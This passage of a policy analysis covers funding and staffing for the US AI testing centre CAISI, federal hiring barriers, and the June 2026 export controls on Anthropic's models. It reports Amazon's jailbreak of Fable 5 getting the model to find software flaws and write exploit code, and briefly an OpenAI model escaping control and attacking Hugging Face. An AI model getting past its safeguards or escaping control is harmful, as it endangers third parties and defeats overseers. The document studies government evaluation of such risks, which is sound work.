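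Testing whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon may also require classified information. A chemist can check whether the model's answer is correct, but judging whether it removes a real obstacle may depend on knowing where past weapons programmes got stuck. CAISI's official role is to lead unclassified evaluations. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have the relevant experts.

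### Who sees the results

A company that gives CAISI early access can use the findings to fix its safeguards, and other agencies can use them when they buy AI. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluations for a federal AI service called USAi.

Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The halt may not have been complete, since CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Without published results, outside researchers cannot check the tests for mistakes, and Congress has less evidence for judging CAISI's value.

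### How the $84 million estimate works

The Institute for Progress starts from a 2026 CAISI budget of $15 million, of which $10 million was CAISI's appropriation. The other $5 million was half of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to agencies' technology. The loan period ended in September 2026, so CAISI now has closer to $10 million unless NIST has found it more money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the instructions to NIST, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research but only "up to" $10 million for new work through CAISI.

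The estimated cost of one post at NIST is about $351,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone.

Four groups of tasks come next. Dividing each group's cost by the price of a post gives almost exactly a whole number of people, so the groups seem to consist entirely of staff:

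- Bringing AI expertise into government, for example by hiring researchers and running hackathons, costs $3.5 million, or 10 posts.
- Developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million, or 70 posts.
- Running the tests and monitoring AI around the world costs $13.7 million, or 39 posts.
- Sharing findings, working on international standards and coordinating with industry costs $10.2 million, or 29 posts.

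These 148 posts cost $52 million. The Institute for Progress adds one manager or support worker for every six to ten technical staff, then 10 per cent for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing.

Those ratios imply 15 to 25 support staff, which puts pay at $57 million to $61 million and the final total at $74 million to $79 million, somewhat short of $84 million. Reaching $84 million would take about 36 support staff, or one for every four technical posts. The full calculation is in a spreadsheet, and the text describes $84 million as "at least" what CAISI needs in one place and "up to" what it needs in another. Based on the published ratios, $84 million looks like the top of a range.

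### Which assumptions matter most

All other costs are calculated as a percentage of salaries, so the total is proportional to the number of posts. With these costs included, each post costs about $456,000. According to the House Science Committee, the administration requested $16.053 million in its budget for CAISI's expansion and 34 new AI posts, or about $472,000 per post. The estimate per post therefore looks realistic, and the main uncertainty is how many people CAISI needs.

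Nearly half of the 148 staff would build tests and standards. The Institute for Progress argues that this work can be done early, because a finished test "can run for many years" before it needs major changes, which frees staff for other tasks. If CAISI could later cut half of these posts, its annual cost would fall by about $16 million.

That seems optimistic. The best models could already answer two-thirds of DualChem's questions when it came out, and officials learn nothing from a test that every model passes. If tests become too easy within a year or two, CAISI will need most of the 70 people permanently. It could need fewer if Energy and Homeland Security share the work, or many more if it takes on open research problems such as finding backdoors, for which the estimate is deliberately cautious.

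The estimate for computing affects the total less but could be further off. Eight per cent comes to about $5.7 million a year, so doubling it would add only that much again. But testing an AI agent that works for hours, in several set-ups and with repeated attempts, uses far more computing than testing a model on 600 questions. If computing cost half as much as staff and overheads combined, the total would be about $114 million.

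The extra 10 per cent for overheads may count some costs twice, because the multiplier of 1.8 already covers much of NIST's running costs. Removing the 10 per cent would lower the total by about $7.6 million.

A smaller version of CAISI, costing $26 million a year, would still run the core tests on new American and foreign models. It would check whether the models can hack or help with weapons, and whether they contain backdoors or Chinese government propaganda. It would do only basic research on foreign competition, hold two meetings a year with outside groups and have little capacity to help the intelligence agencies decide what to look for. According to the estimate, this is the smallest version that would contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan.

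### What Congress and the administration have offered

The president's request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, close to the smaller version. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million. About $5 million of the increase is for researching and publishing evaluations and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values."

In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million. The table shows how many posts each amount would fund at $456,000 per post.

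| Amount a year | Source of the figure | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 22 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress, smaller version | 57 |
| $27 million | President's 2027 request | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, full version | 184 |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 219 |

The $20 million reflects a House rule more than an estimate of what CAISI needs. According to Transformer, House rules stop a new bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and CAISI's ceiling is $20 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million at the House Science Committee's June meeting,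 then withdrew it. He admitted that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure and promised to work on it before the bill went further.

Support for more CAISI funding extends well beyond the committee. In April, 26 organisations asked appropriators for an increase, without naming an amount, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The signatories included AI safety groups, the software company Workday and the Institute for Progress, so the institute's costing comes from a group that campaigns for a bigger budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

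None of this support has yet become an appropriation. The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 spending bill for the Commerce Department on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, about $118 million less than in 2026, so any growth at CAISI would have to come from a smaller total. The same NIST account would also provide $274.6 million, more than three times the full $84 million, for projects chosen by individual members.

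The bill has not become law, and the December stopgap would normally keep CAISI at its 2026 funding level. The White House asked for exceptions for defence, wildfires and other priorities, but Trapnell does not mention AI testing among them.

The Commerce Department could act without waiting for Congress. It can shift money within NIST, and it has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies can also pay CAISI to test models for them. A one-off grant could pay for computing or for building a test, but it is a poor way to pay permanent staff. The Institute for Progress also wants a foundation that could accept private donations for NIST projects.

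### The British institute

Britain already spends about what the Institute for Progress proposes. Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The ratios differ because Transformer counts CAISI's loan and ABC News does not, but both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

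These ratios also suggest that the British institute spends more per employee, perhaps nearly twice as much. If computing explains much of the difference, the 8 per cent in the American estimate is too low.

The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does. This is a weak argument, because testing a model costs about the same in either country, regardless of the size of the government's budget.

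OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the larger British institute and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. But companies choose what to include in these documents, and both had credited CAISI's findings before. The British institute also has closer links to the rest of its government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, so more money alone might not give CAISI the same standing. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports AI safety work, and its article favours a stronger CAISI.

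### What a permanent legal basis would change

Because no law authorizes CAISI, a commerce secretary could rename and redirect it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June, would write the centre into law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that under the act CAISI would do much what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more." A secure future could also help it recruit.

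The act would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one as well. CAISI mainly needs people, so a low cap could hold it back even if Congress later provided the money.

A law can also leave CAISI with very little power. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) proposes a centre that would last six years, with $10 million for 2027. The bill lists testing among the things the centre "may" do, but gives it no new enforcement powers and does not require companies to share anything. It also bars all federal, state and local agencies from using information a company shares with the centre to regulate that company.

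The ban has a sensible purpose, because a company will be more open about a weakness if the admission cannot be used against it. But it would also stop a future regulator from acting on some of the best evidence the government held. The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success, but it would not make the centre publish test results, so it would not have prevented the halt in June. It would also give staff a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity, which would help if officials tried to alter a finding.

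The Great American AI Act draft would go much further by requiring developers of frontier models to use an independent auditor licensed by CAISI, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would have to decide which auditors qualify for a licence and supervise their work. Its $100 million would therefore pay for duties that the $84 million estimate leaves out.

Transformer reports that the draft has almost no chance in this Congress, because most Democrats thought its provision overriding many state AI laws was too broad. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. Any parts that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

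### Where CAISI should sit

The Great American AI Act draft would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only order a study of such a move. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might hesitate over a finding that hurts an American company. The Energy Department's supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts would help with the classified tests.

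NIST also has advantages. It has worked with industry on measurement for more than a century and does not regulate AI companies, which makes it easier for them to share unreleased models. A company might be more guarded with the War Department, a potential customer. Moving CAISI would also take up its small staff's time. The case for moving grows stronger if Congress gives CAISI licensing powers, since a licensing body cannot rely on goodwill in the same way.

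In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a different structure, in which the Commerce Department would sponsor a new federally funded research centre and an outside organisation would run it under a long-term agreement. Such centres can usually offer better pay than the civil service. This one would study AI security and support export controls, building on CAISI's expertise.

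### Whether companies could do the testing better

AI companies know their own models best and have far more computing power than CAISI. Private evaluators can pay more than the government, a problem Kratsios raised in July. Even the Institute for Progress accepts that industry "already excels" at measuring general ability, and it allots few staff to that work in its estimate. DualChem shows that a private firm can build a serious test and run it on dozens of models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about.

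Scale sells evaluations, so its confidence is unsurprising. Its first benchmark with CAISI took twenty months. Fenkell also said that the government must itself analyse the results and decide what to do about them. Doing that well requires staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and they are unlikely to keep that skill unless they run tests themselves.

Companies' own testing has failed seriously at least once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The incident shows that the best access to a model is not enough, though CAISI might well have missed the danger too. A company under pressure to release a product also has reasons to stop looking for problems. And it cannot compare its unreleased model with a rival's, which it has no access to.

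Independent auditors would solve part of this problem. They could work for several developers and specialise in testing, but if the developers choose and pay them, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Licensing lets the government punish lenient auditors, but only if it can spot them, which means repeating some of their tests.

Contracting therefore makes most sense for building tests, which would take 70 staff under the estimate. Moving half of that work to private firms would cut CAISI's own costs by about $16 million, but much of the saving would go to paying those firms. The 39 people who would run tests and follow developments abroad would be harder to replace with contractors. They would see several companies' unreleased models and sometimes classified intelligence, and a contractor that also sold services to those companies would have a conflict of interest.

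## Why federal agencies struggle to hire AI experts

Most of the money proposed for CAISI would pay for staff, whom the centre would have to recruit through a slow system. The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk, citing the Office of Personnel Management. Jobs that need a security clearance can take much longer to fill. Federal pay is also lower, and the most an engineer can normally earn is about half the median pay at an AI company.

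### From vacancy to first day

OPM's standard model allows 80 days from a manager's decision to fill a post to the new employee's first day. The *FFAS 80-day Hiring Roadmap*, an Agriculture Department version of the model, divides the time as follows.

| Step | Maximum days |
|---|---|
| Confirm the need and request the hire | 2 |
| Classify the post, which sets its grade and pay | 10 |
| Decide how to assess applicants | 10 |
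| Write the job announcement | 3 |
| Advertise the job | 10 |
| Check qualifications and list eligible applicants | 10 |
| Interview and choose | 15 |
| Make a tentative offer | 2 |
| Check the candidate's suitability | 6 |
| Make the final offer and bring the person in | 12 |

The first 25 days of hiring can pass before anyone outside the agency hears of the job. If the agency sets the pay grade too low or writes a vague job description during that time, it loses experts without knowing it, because they don't apply.

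Few of the personnel staff who judge applications know much about AI. Ordinary hiring rules also require them to rate and rank applicants and to give veterans preference. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in an August 2026 post that veterans' preference had made it hard to hire through the US Tech Force, a new recruitment programme for engineers. He spent a period on administrative leave after the post, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

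Agencies also lose candidates after finding them. OPM's *Hiring Process Analysis Tool* warns that if the process is too slow, the best candidate may lose interest or take another job. In the Presidential Management Fellows programme, OPM chose finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* reports that over the ten years before the programme closed in 2025, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. Long waits probably drove some away, and agencies also had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired.

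### Security clearances

The 80-day hiring schedule allows six days for vetting, which is enough for a simple records check but far too short for a clearance. In the first three months of 2026, full vetting took an average of 148 days for high-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret clearance, and 85 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those with Secret clearance. The targets are 75 and 40 days. These figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, and the averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If vetting took 148 days and every other step ran on schedule, hiring would take 222 days instead of 80.

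Vetting for high-risk posts is considerably faster than in summer 2025, when it took 220 days, but the backlog of investigations has been growing again since January 2026. Using contractors doesn't avoid the wait. ClearanceJobs reports that a contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, more than half of which comes after investigators have finished, while officials decide whether to grant the clearance.

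About 80 per cent of people in vetting can start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, though only about half of agencies supplied data. For high-risk posts the preliminary check takes about 24 days, which would bring the 80-day hire to 98 days. New employees may still have to wait for access to secret material, so starting early helps a software engineer more than someone testing whether a model can explain how to build a weapon.

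Agencies can also grant interim clearances, but the Institute for Law & AI finds that they do so unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the chance that the final clearance will be denied. When leaders made it a priority, officials cleared some political appointees within days. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work because of vetting, although it does not estimate how many.

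### The pay limits

In 2025 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal professionals, had a maximum salary of $195,200. According to the America First Policy Institute, agencies can add annual bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, and awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with approval. But salary, bonuses and awards together could not exceed $250,600.

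For an expert already on the maximum salary, the overall cap makes the larger bonus worth little more than the smaller one. A 25 per cent bonus brings pay to $244,000. A 50 per cent bonus, which needs OPM's approval, would bring it to $292,800, but the cap cuts this to $250,600. The larger bonus therefore adds only $6,600, which the agency could have paid as an award without OPM's approval.

Median pay for software engineers at AI companies is more than $500,000, according to the institute, which uses data from the pay website Levels.fyi. That is more than twice the federal maximum. Meta has reportedly offered individual researchers packages worth up to $1.5 billion, but the engineers most agencies want are unlikely to get such offers.

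OPM can approve "critical position pay" above the cap for particular posts. Britain went further and exempted its AI Security Institute from civil service pay limits, which may help explain why the institute spends more per employee than CAISI.

### Giving up shares

Engineers at AI companies often receive part of their pay as shares that become theirs over several years. Those who leave early for a federal job usually lose the remaining shares, which can be worth more than the difference in salary.

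Federal ethics law also bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances. An engineer who joins from an AI company and still owns its shares therefore has to sell them, stay out of matters that would affect their value, or obtain a waiver.

Many employees of AI companies expect them to become much more valuable, which makes selling their shares unattractive. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell. The engineer could instead keep the shares and stay out of conflicting matters, but that can defeat the purpose of the hire. Someone with OpenAI shares probably could not test OpenAI's models, and might have to avoid testing its rivals' models too. The rule exists because nobody should judge the safety of a product if they would profit from it passing.

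The Tech Force has tried to reduce the rule's effect. Participating companies can nominate employees, who must take unpaid leave or resign, and the programme expects most of them to keep shares they have not yet received. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved this arrangement for managers who join from industry, which worried ethics experts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Ethics officials may still have to review each person's holdings against each project, so a recruit may accept the job without knowing which projects they will be barred from.

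### Ways around the ordinary process

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip most of the rating and ranking when candidates are scarce or the need is urgent. OPM has approved it for technical AI jobs until 2028. It helps an agency that already has a good applicant, but the pay limits, vetting and ethics rules still apply.

"Excepted service" appointments also avoid the standard procedures and let agencies recruit a particular person. The Tech Force uses one type, called Schedule A. Its first round of applications closed on 2 February 2026, and by late May only ten people had started work. Few personnel offices had experience of hiring from a central list, and some were confused about which rules applied, which limits how much time the exemption can save.

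The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost of their salaries. CAISI already recruits guest researchers and works with non-profits, as Smith (2026) notes in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. But the act does not cover private companies, where most experts on frontier models work.

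The Pentagon has more freedom to hire. It can bring in company employees for fixed terms through an exchange programme. It can also appoint a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal hiring rules and pay them more than comparable staff. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to let other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each on similar terms. Twenty would be a large number compared with the staff of CAISI, whose 2026 appropriation would pay for only about 22 posts.

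Special government employees can work at an agency for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This suits people who are unwilling to leave an AI company, but it creates the most serious conflicts of interest.

### The hiring drive of 2023–24 and the cuts of 2025

The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in the year starting October 2023, the Institute for Law & AI reports. The US Digital Corps, a separate program for early-career technologists, took on 70 fellows in 2024 but has not brought in a new class since President Trump returned to office.

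The 2025 cuts were far larger than either programme. According to GAO figures in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*, nearly 378,000 employees left 22 major agencies that year and about 127,000 joined, a net loss of about 251,000. Those who left government included almost 20,000 technology workers. Most of these workers were probably not AI experts, but agencies need people who understand their existing systems to connect AI to them. In March 2025 the General Services Administration also closed 18F, its in-house team of software specialists.

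### The US Tech Force

The administration launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit 1,000 engineers, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. OPM advertises the jobs and tests the candidates, while agencies choose, hire and pay them. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, according to the America First Policy Institute.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had said all 1,000 people might be hired by the end of March 2026. In late May the programme had 180 to 200 hires, but nearly all were still waiting to start. About 60 people had started by June. On 17 November Kupor put the number at "just about 500", half the original goal. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop the programme would still reach 1,000.

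That is one engineer at work for every 70 expressions of interest. The ratio does not show how selective the programme is, because registering interest takes little effort and many who did so may never have applied. OPM's May count is more useful because it shows a long queue of people who had accepted a job but not yet started. It is unclear how many people left the queue.

The Tech Force also does little for CAISI directly. Most of its engineers modernise computer systems, build applications or help agencies adopt AI. The Institute for Law & AI suggests adding frontier model evaluation to their duties, which might attract stronger candidates because few jobs outside government offer similar national security work.

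Agencies have to pay the salaries from their existing budgets, which could also slow the programme. The America First Policy Institute proposes that Congress provide $50 million to cover a third of each salary. That would come to $50,000 for each of 1,000 people, a third of the lowest Tech Force salary of $150,000.

Nobody can measure retention yet, because the first fellow started in spring 2026 and the first full two-year terms end in 2028. The Digital Corps aimed to move its recruits into permanent jobs, but the Tech Force does not necessarily expect people to stay, and its partner companies promise to consider fellows for jobs afterwards. If everyone leaves after two years, agencies will need 500 new recruits a year to keep 1,000 in place. The president could make it easier for fellows to stay by letting them move into permanent posts without competing against outside applicants, as former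 Peace Corps volunteers can.

### Whether pay is the main barrier

Federal personnel chiefs most often cite pay as a barrier to hiring digital specialists. In a survey for the CHCO Council's *2025 Report to Congress* (2026), 76 per cent put uncompetitive pay among their top three barriers, followed by weak recruitment at 36 per cent. But the survey covered a few dozen officials at most, and they were describing why other people turn down government jobs. They also have less reason to blame delays that their own offices cause.

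The Tech Force is a rough test of the effect of higher pay. It offers $150,000 to $200,000, while the Digital Corps started its Washington fellows at $86,000. Interest was strong, although heavy publicity and the companies' backing must have helped. Agencies then took eleven months to get 500 people started in their jobs. For early-career engineers, at least, the hiring process looks like a bigger obstacle than pay. The high salaries may also lead experienced staff to resent new graduates who join at a grade that usually takes years to reach.

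Slow hiring also affects jobs unrelated to AI. By the end of 2025, the IRS had brought in only 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it wanted for the 2026 filing season, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Government-wide hiring restrictions that year probably explain part of the shortfall, but competition from AI companies does not.

Pay matters more for senior researchers at the leading labs, who would lose several hundred thousand dollars a year as well as their shares. Some would accept that loss for the right work. The America First Policy Institute notes that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission or its start-up culture. The government can offer a mission, but only 47 per cent of federal workers believe the government meaningfully recognises differences in performance.

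Job security used to make up for some of the lower pay. Since the 2025 cuts, candidates have good reason to count on it less, particularly in temporary posts. Neither higher salaries nor faster vetting would fix this.

Agencies also don't need to attract the typical AI engineer. Even the full version of CAISI would employ fewer than 200 people, so it needs only a few experts willing to take a pay cut. Agencies shouldn't lose those people to a six-month hiring wait, which they can shorten without new pay legislation. Higher pay would then matter most for a few senior posts, where OPM can already make exceptions.

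### A part-time reserve

The America First Policy Institute proposes a Tech Force Reserve of engineers who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year as special government employees. The Pentagon would try it first, with $100 million for pay and clearances. Half a year's work, or 130 days, costs about $125,000 at the top federal rate. At that rate, the $100 million would pay for at most 800 reservists working all 130 days, the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, with nothing left for clearances.

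A part-time reserve would bring in people whom agencies can't hire full-time, and their knowledge would stay current because they would still be building AI systems. However, each member would need the same vetting as a full-time employee while doing at most half the work.

The conflict of interest is harder to manage than the cost. A reservist might learn what the Pentagon plans to buy, or how a rival's model performed in a secret test, and then return to a company that could profit from the information. Full-time recruits from industry can also go back with inside knowledge, but a reservist would do so every year and draw a company salary between periods of service.

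Ethics law also applies to part-time staff and covers their outside employer's finances as well as their own. An engineer from Google or Microsoft would therefore have to stay out of much federal AI work, because both companies sell software across the government. Waivers could narrow the restriction, but each one would weaken the protection against conflicts of interest.

The proposal makes most sense for work in which the reservist's employer has no stake, such as repairing an agency's own software or training its staff, and much less for choosing suppliers, writing rules for AI companies or testing frontier models. Reservists who already hold clearances could also help in an emergency, when an agency has no time to hire. But if the emergency involved one company's model, the engineers who understood it best would work for that company, and the law would bar them from helping unless an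 official granted a waiver.

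## Who decided when new models alarmed the government in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. A few cabinet secretaries and White House aides made the decision in about a day, after Amazon's chief executive told them that his researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

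Much of the story comes from officials and company insiders who spoke anonymously, often with a reason to blame the other side. The president's executive order, the Commerce Department's letters, the companies' statements and testimony to Congress are firmer evidence.

### Mythos Preview and the banks

Anthropic made the first decision in April, when it chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own systems first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 40 more companies after consulting US security agencies.

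Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, which took place on 7 April according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The first reports relied on unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports. It is less clear what technical evidence Bessent and Powell had. Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department that month, and CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos by 21 April, but any results may have come too late for the meeting.

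The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend their networks, waited about two months for Mythos. In April two unnamed sources told Axios that CISA had no access, although the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was already using the model. CISA got full access around 10 June, according to anonymous sources in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the National Cyber Director's office still had not set clear rules for using it.

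By then, CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like." Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) could not establish whether this turmoil caused the delay. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Treasury were both negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, so CISA depended at least partly on other offices for a tool it needed to do its job.

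### The executive order of 2 June

In May President Trump postponed an executive order on advanced AI, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

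The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which ones qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the framework for early access. The order's published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lists NIST among the bodies they must consult but does not mention CAISI. The order does not specifically require the NSA director to consult even NIST when deciding whether a particular model qualifies.

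The NSA is a reasonable choice, since it knows more about cyberattacks than a small civilian office can. But it both sets the standard and judges models against it, and nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, several of which already do secret work for the Pentagon.

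The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, although the department had not specifically requested 2027 funding for one. The order also put CISA partly in charge of the framework for frontier models about a week before the agency had full access to such a model.

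The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, so the government had no agreed procedure for handling a problem with them. The order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing.

### The export controls of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 to get past its safeguards.

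The fullest accounts of what followed are Herrera and Nolan's and Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). The table shows how much of the sequence rests on anonymous sources. All times are local to Washington.

| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Bessent about the jailbreak | Unnamed sources familiar with Amazon |
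| 12 June, morning | Bessent, Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others discuss a response | Unnamed officials |
| About noon | Officials ask for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who joins a call within 75 minutes | A person close to Anthropic |
| Afternoon | Amodei speaks to officials three times | Unnamed officials |
| Afternoon | The Commerce Department sets a 90-minute deadline | A source familiar with Anthropic |
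| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls | Anthropic's public statement |
| By 10 pm | Anthropic has taken both models offline | Herrera and Nolan |

Officials described a 24-hour effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, while Anthropic's side complained of having no warning. If the times are right, these accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officials spent a day on the problem but their contact with the company before the letter lasted little more than five hours.

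Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. No interagency review took place. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

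Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write the export laws to cover software that people use over the internet. The controls ended before a court ruled on that argument.

### What evidence the officials had

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at the findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that other companies' models could do what Fable had done.

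Anthropic later tested this. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code. These are the company's own results, and it had a great deal to gain from them. But it was right to test whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere.

Officials had a reason not to wait for the answer, since Fable was already in public use and a technique that exposed minor abilities might soon have exposed the dangerous ones. Even so, CAISI is well able to make this kind of comparison. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's capabilities, and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. It isn't known whether anyone asked CAISI to check the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter.

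When members of Congress asked Kessler in July whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He did not describe the evaluation or say that CAISI had recommended the controls.

The jailbreak may also have been only part of the reason. It concerned Fable's safeguards, but the letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and had gone only to trusted partners. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* better explains why the letter covered Mythos 5, though it relies on an unnamed source. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations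 to the 111 already approved for Mythos access, and the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. Jassy's call may therefore have triggered a decision that security officials already wanted.

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, publicly defended the administration, saying that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Fortune (2026) reported that he also denied any connection between the June decision and Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models in response. No document shows that this dispute caused the June decision, but it left little goodwill on either side.

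### The reversal and GPT-5.6

Fall began technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles, who had both taken part in the original discussions, then pressed the Commerce Department to reach a settlement. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

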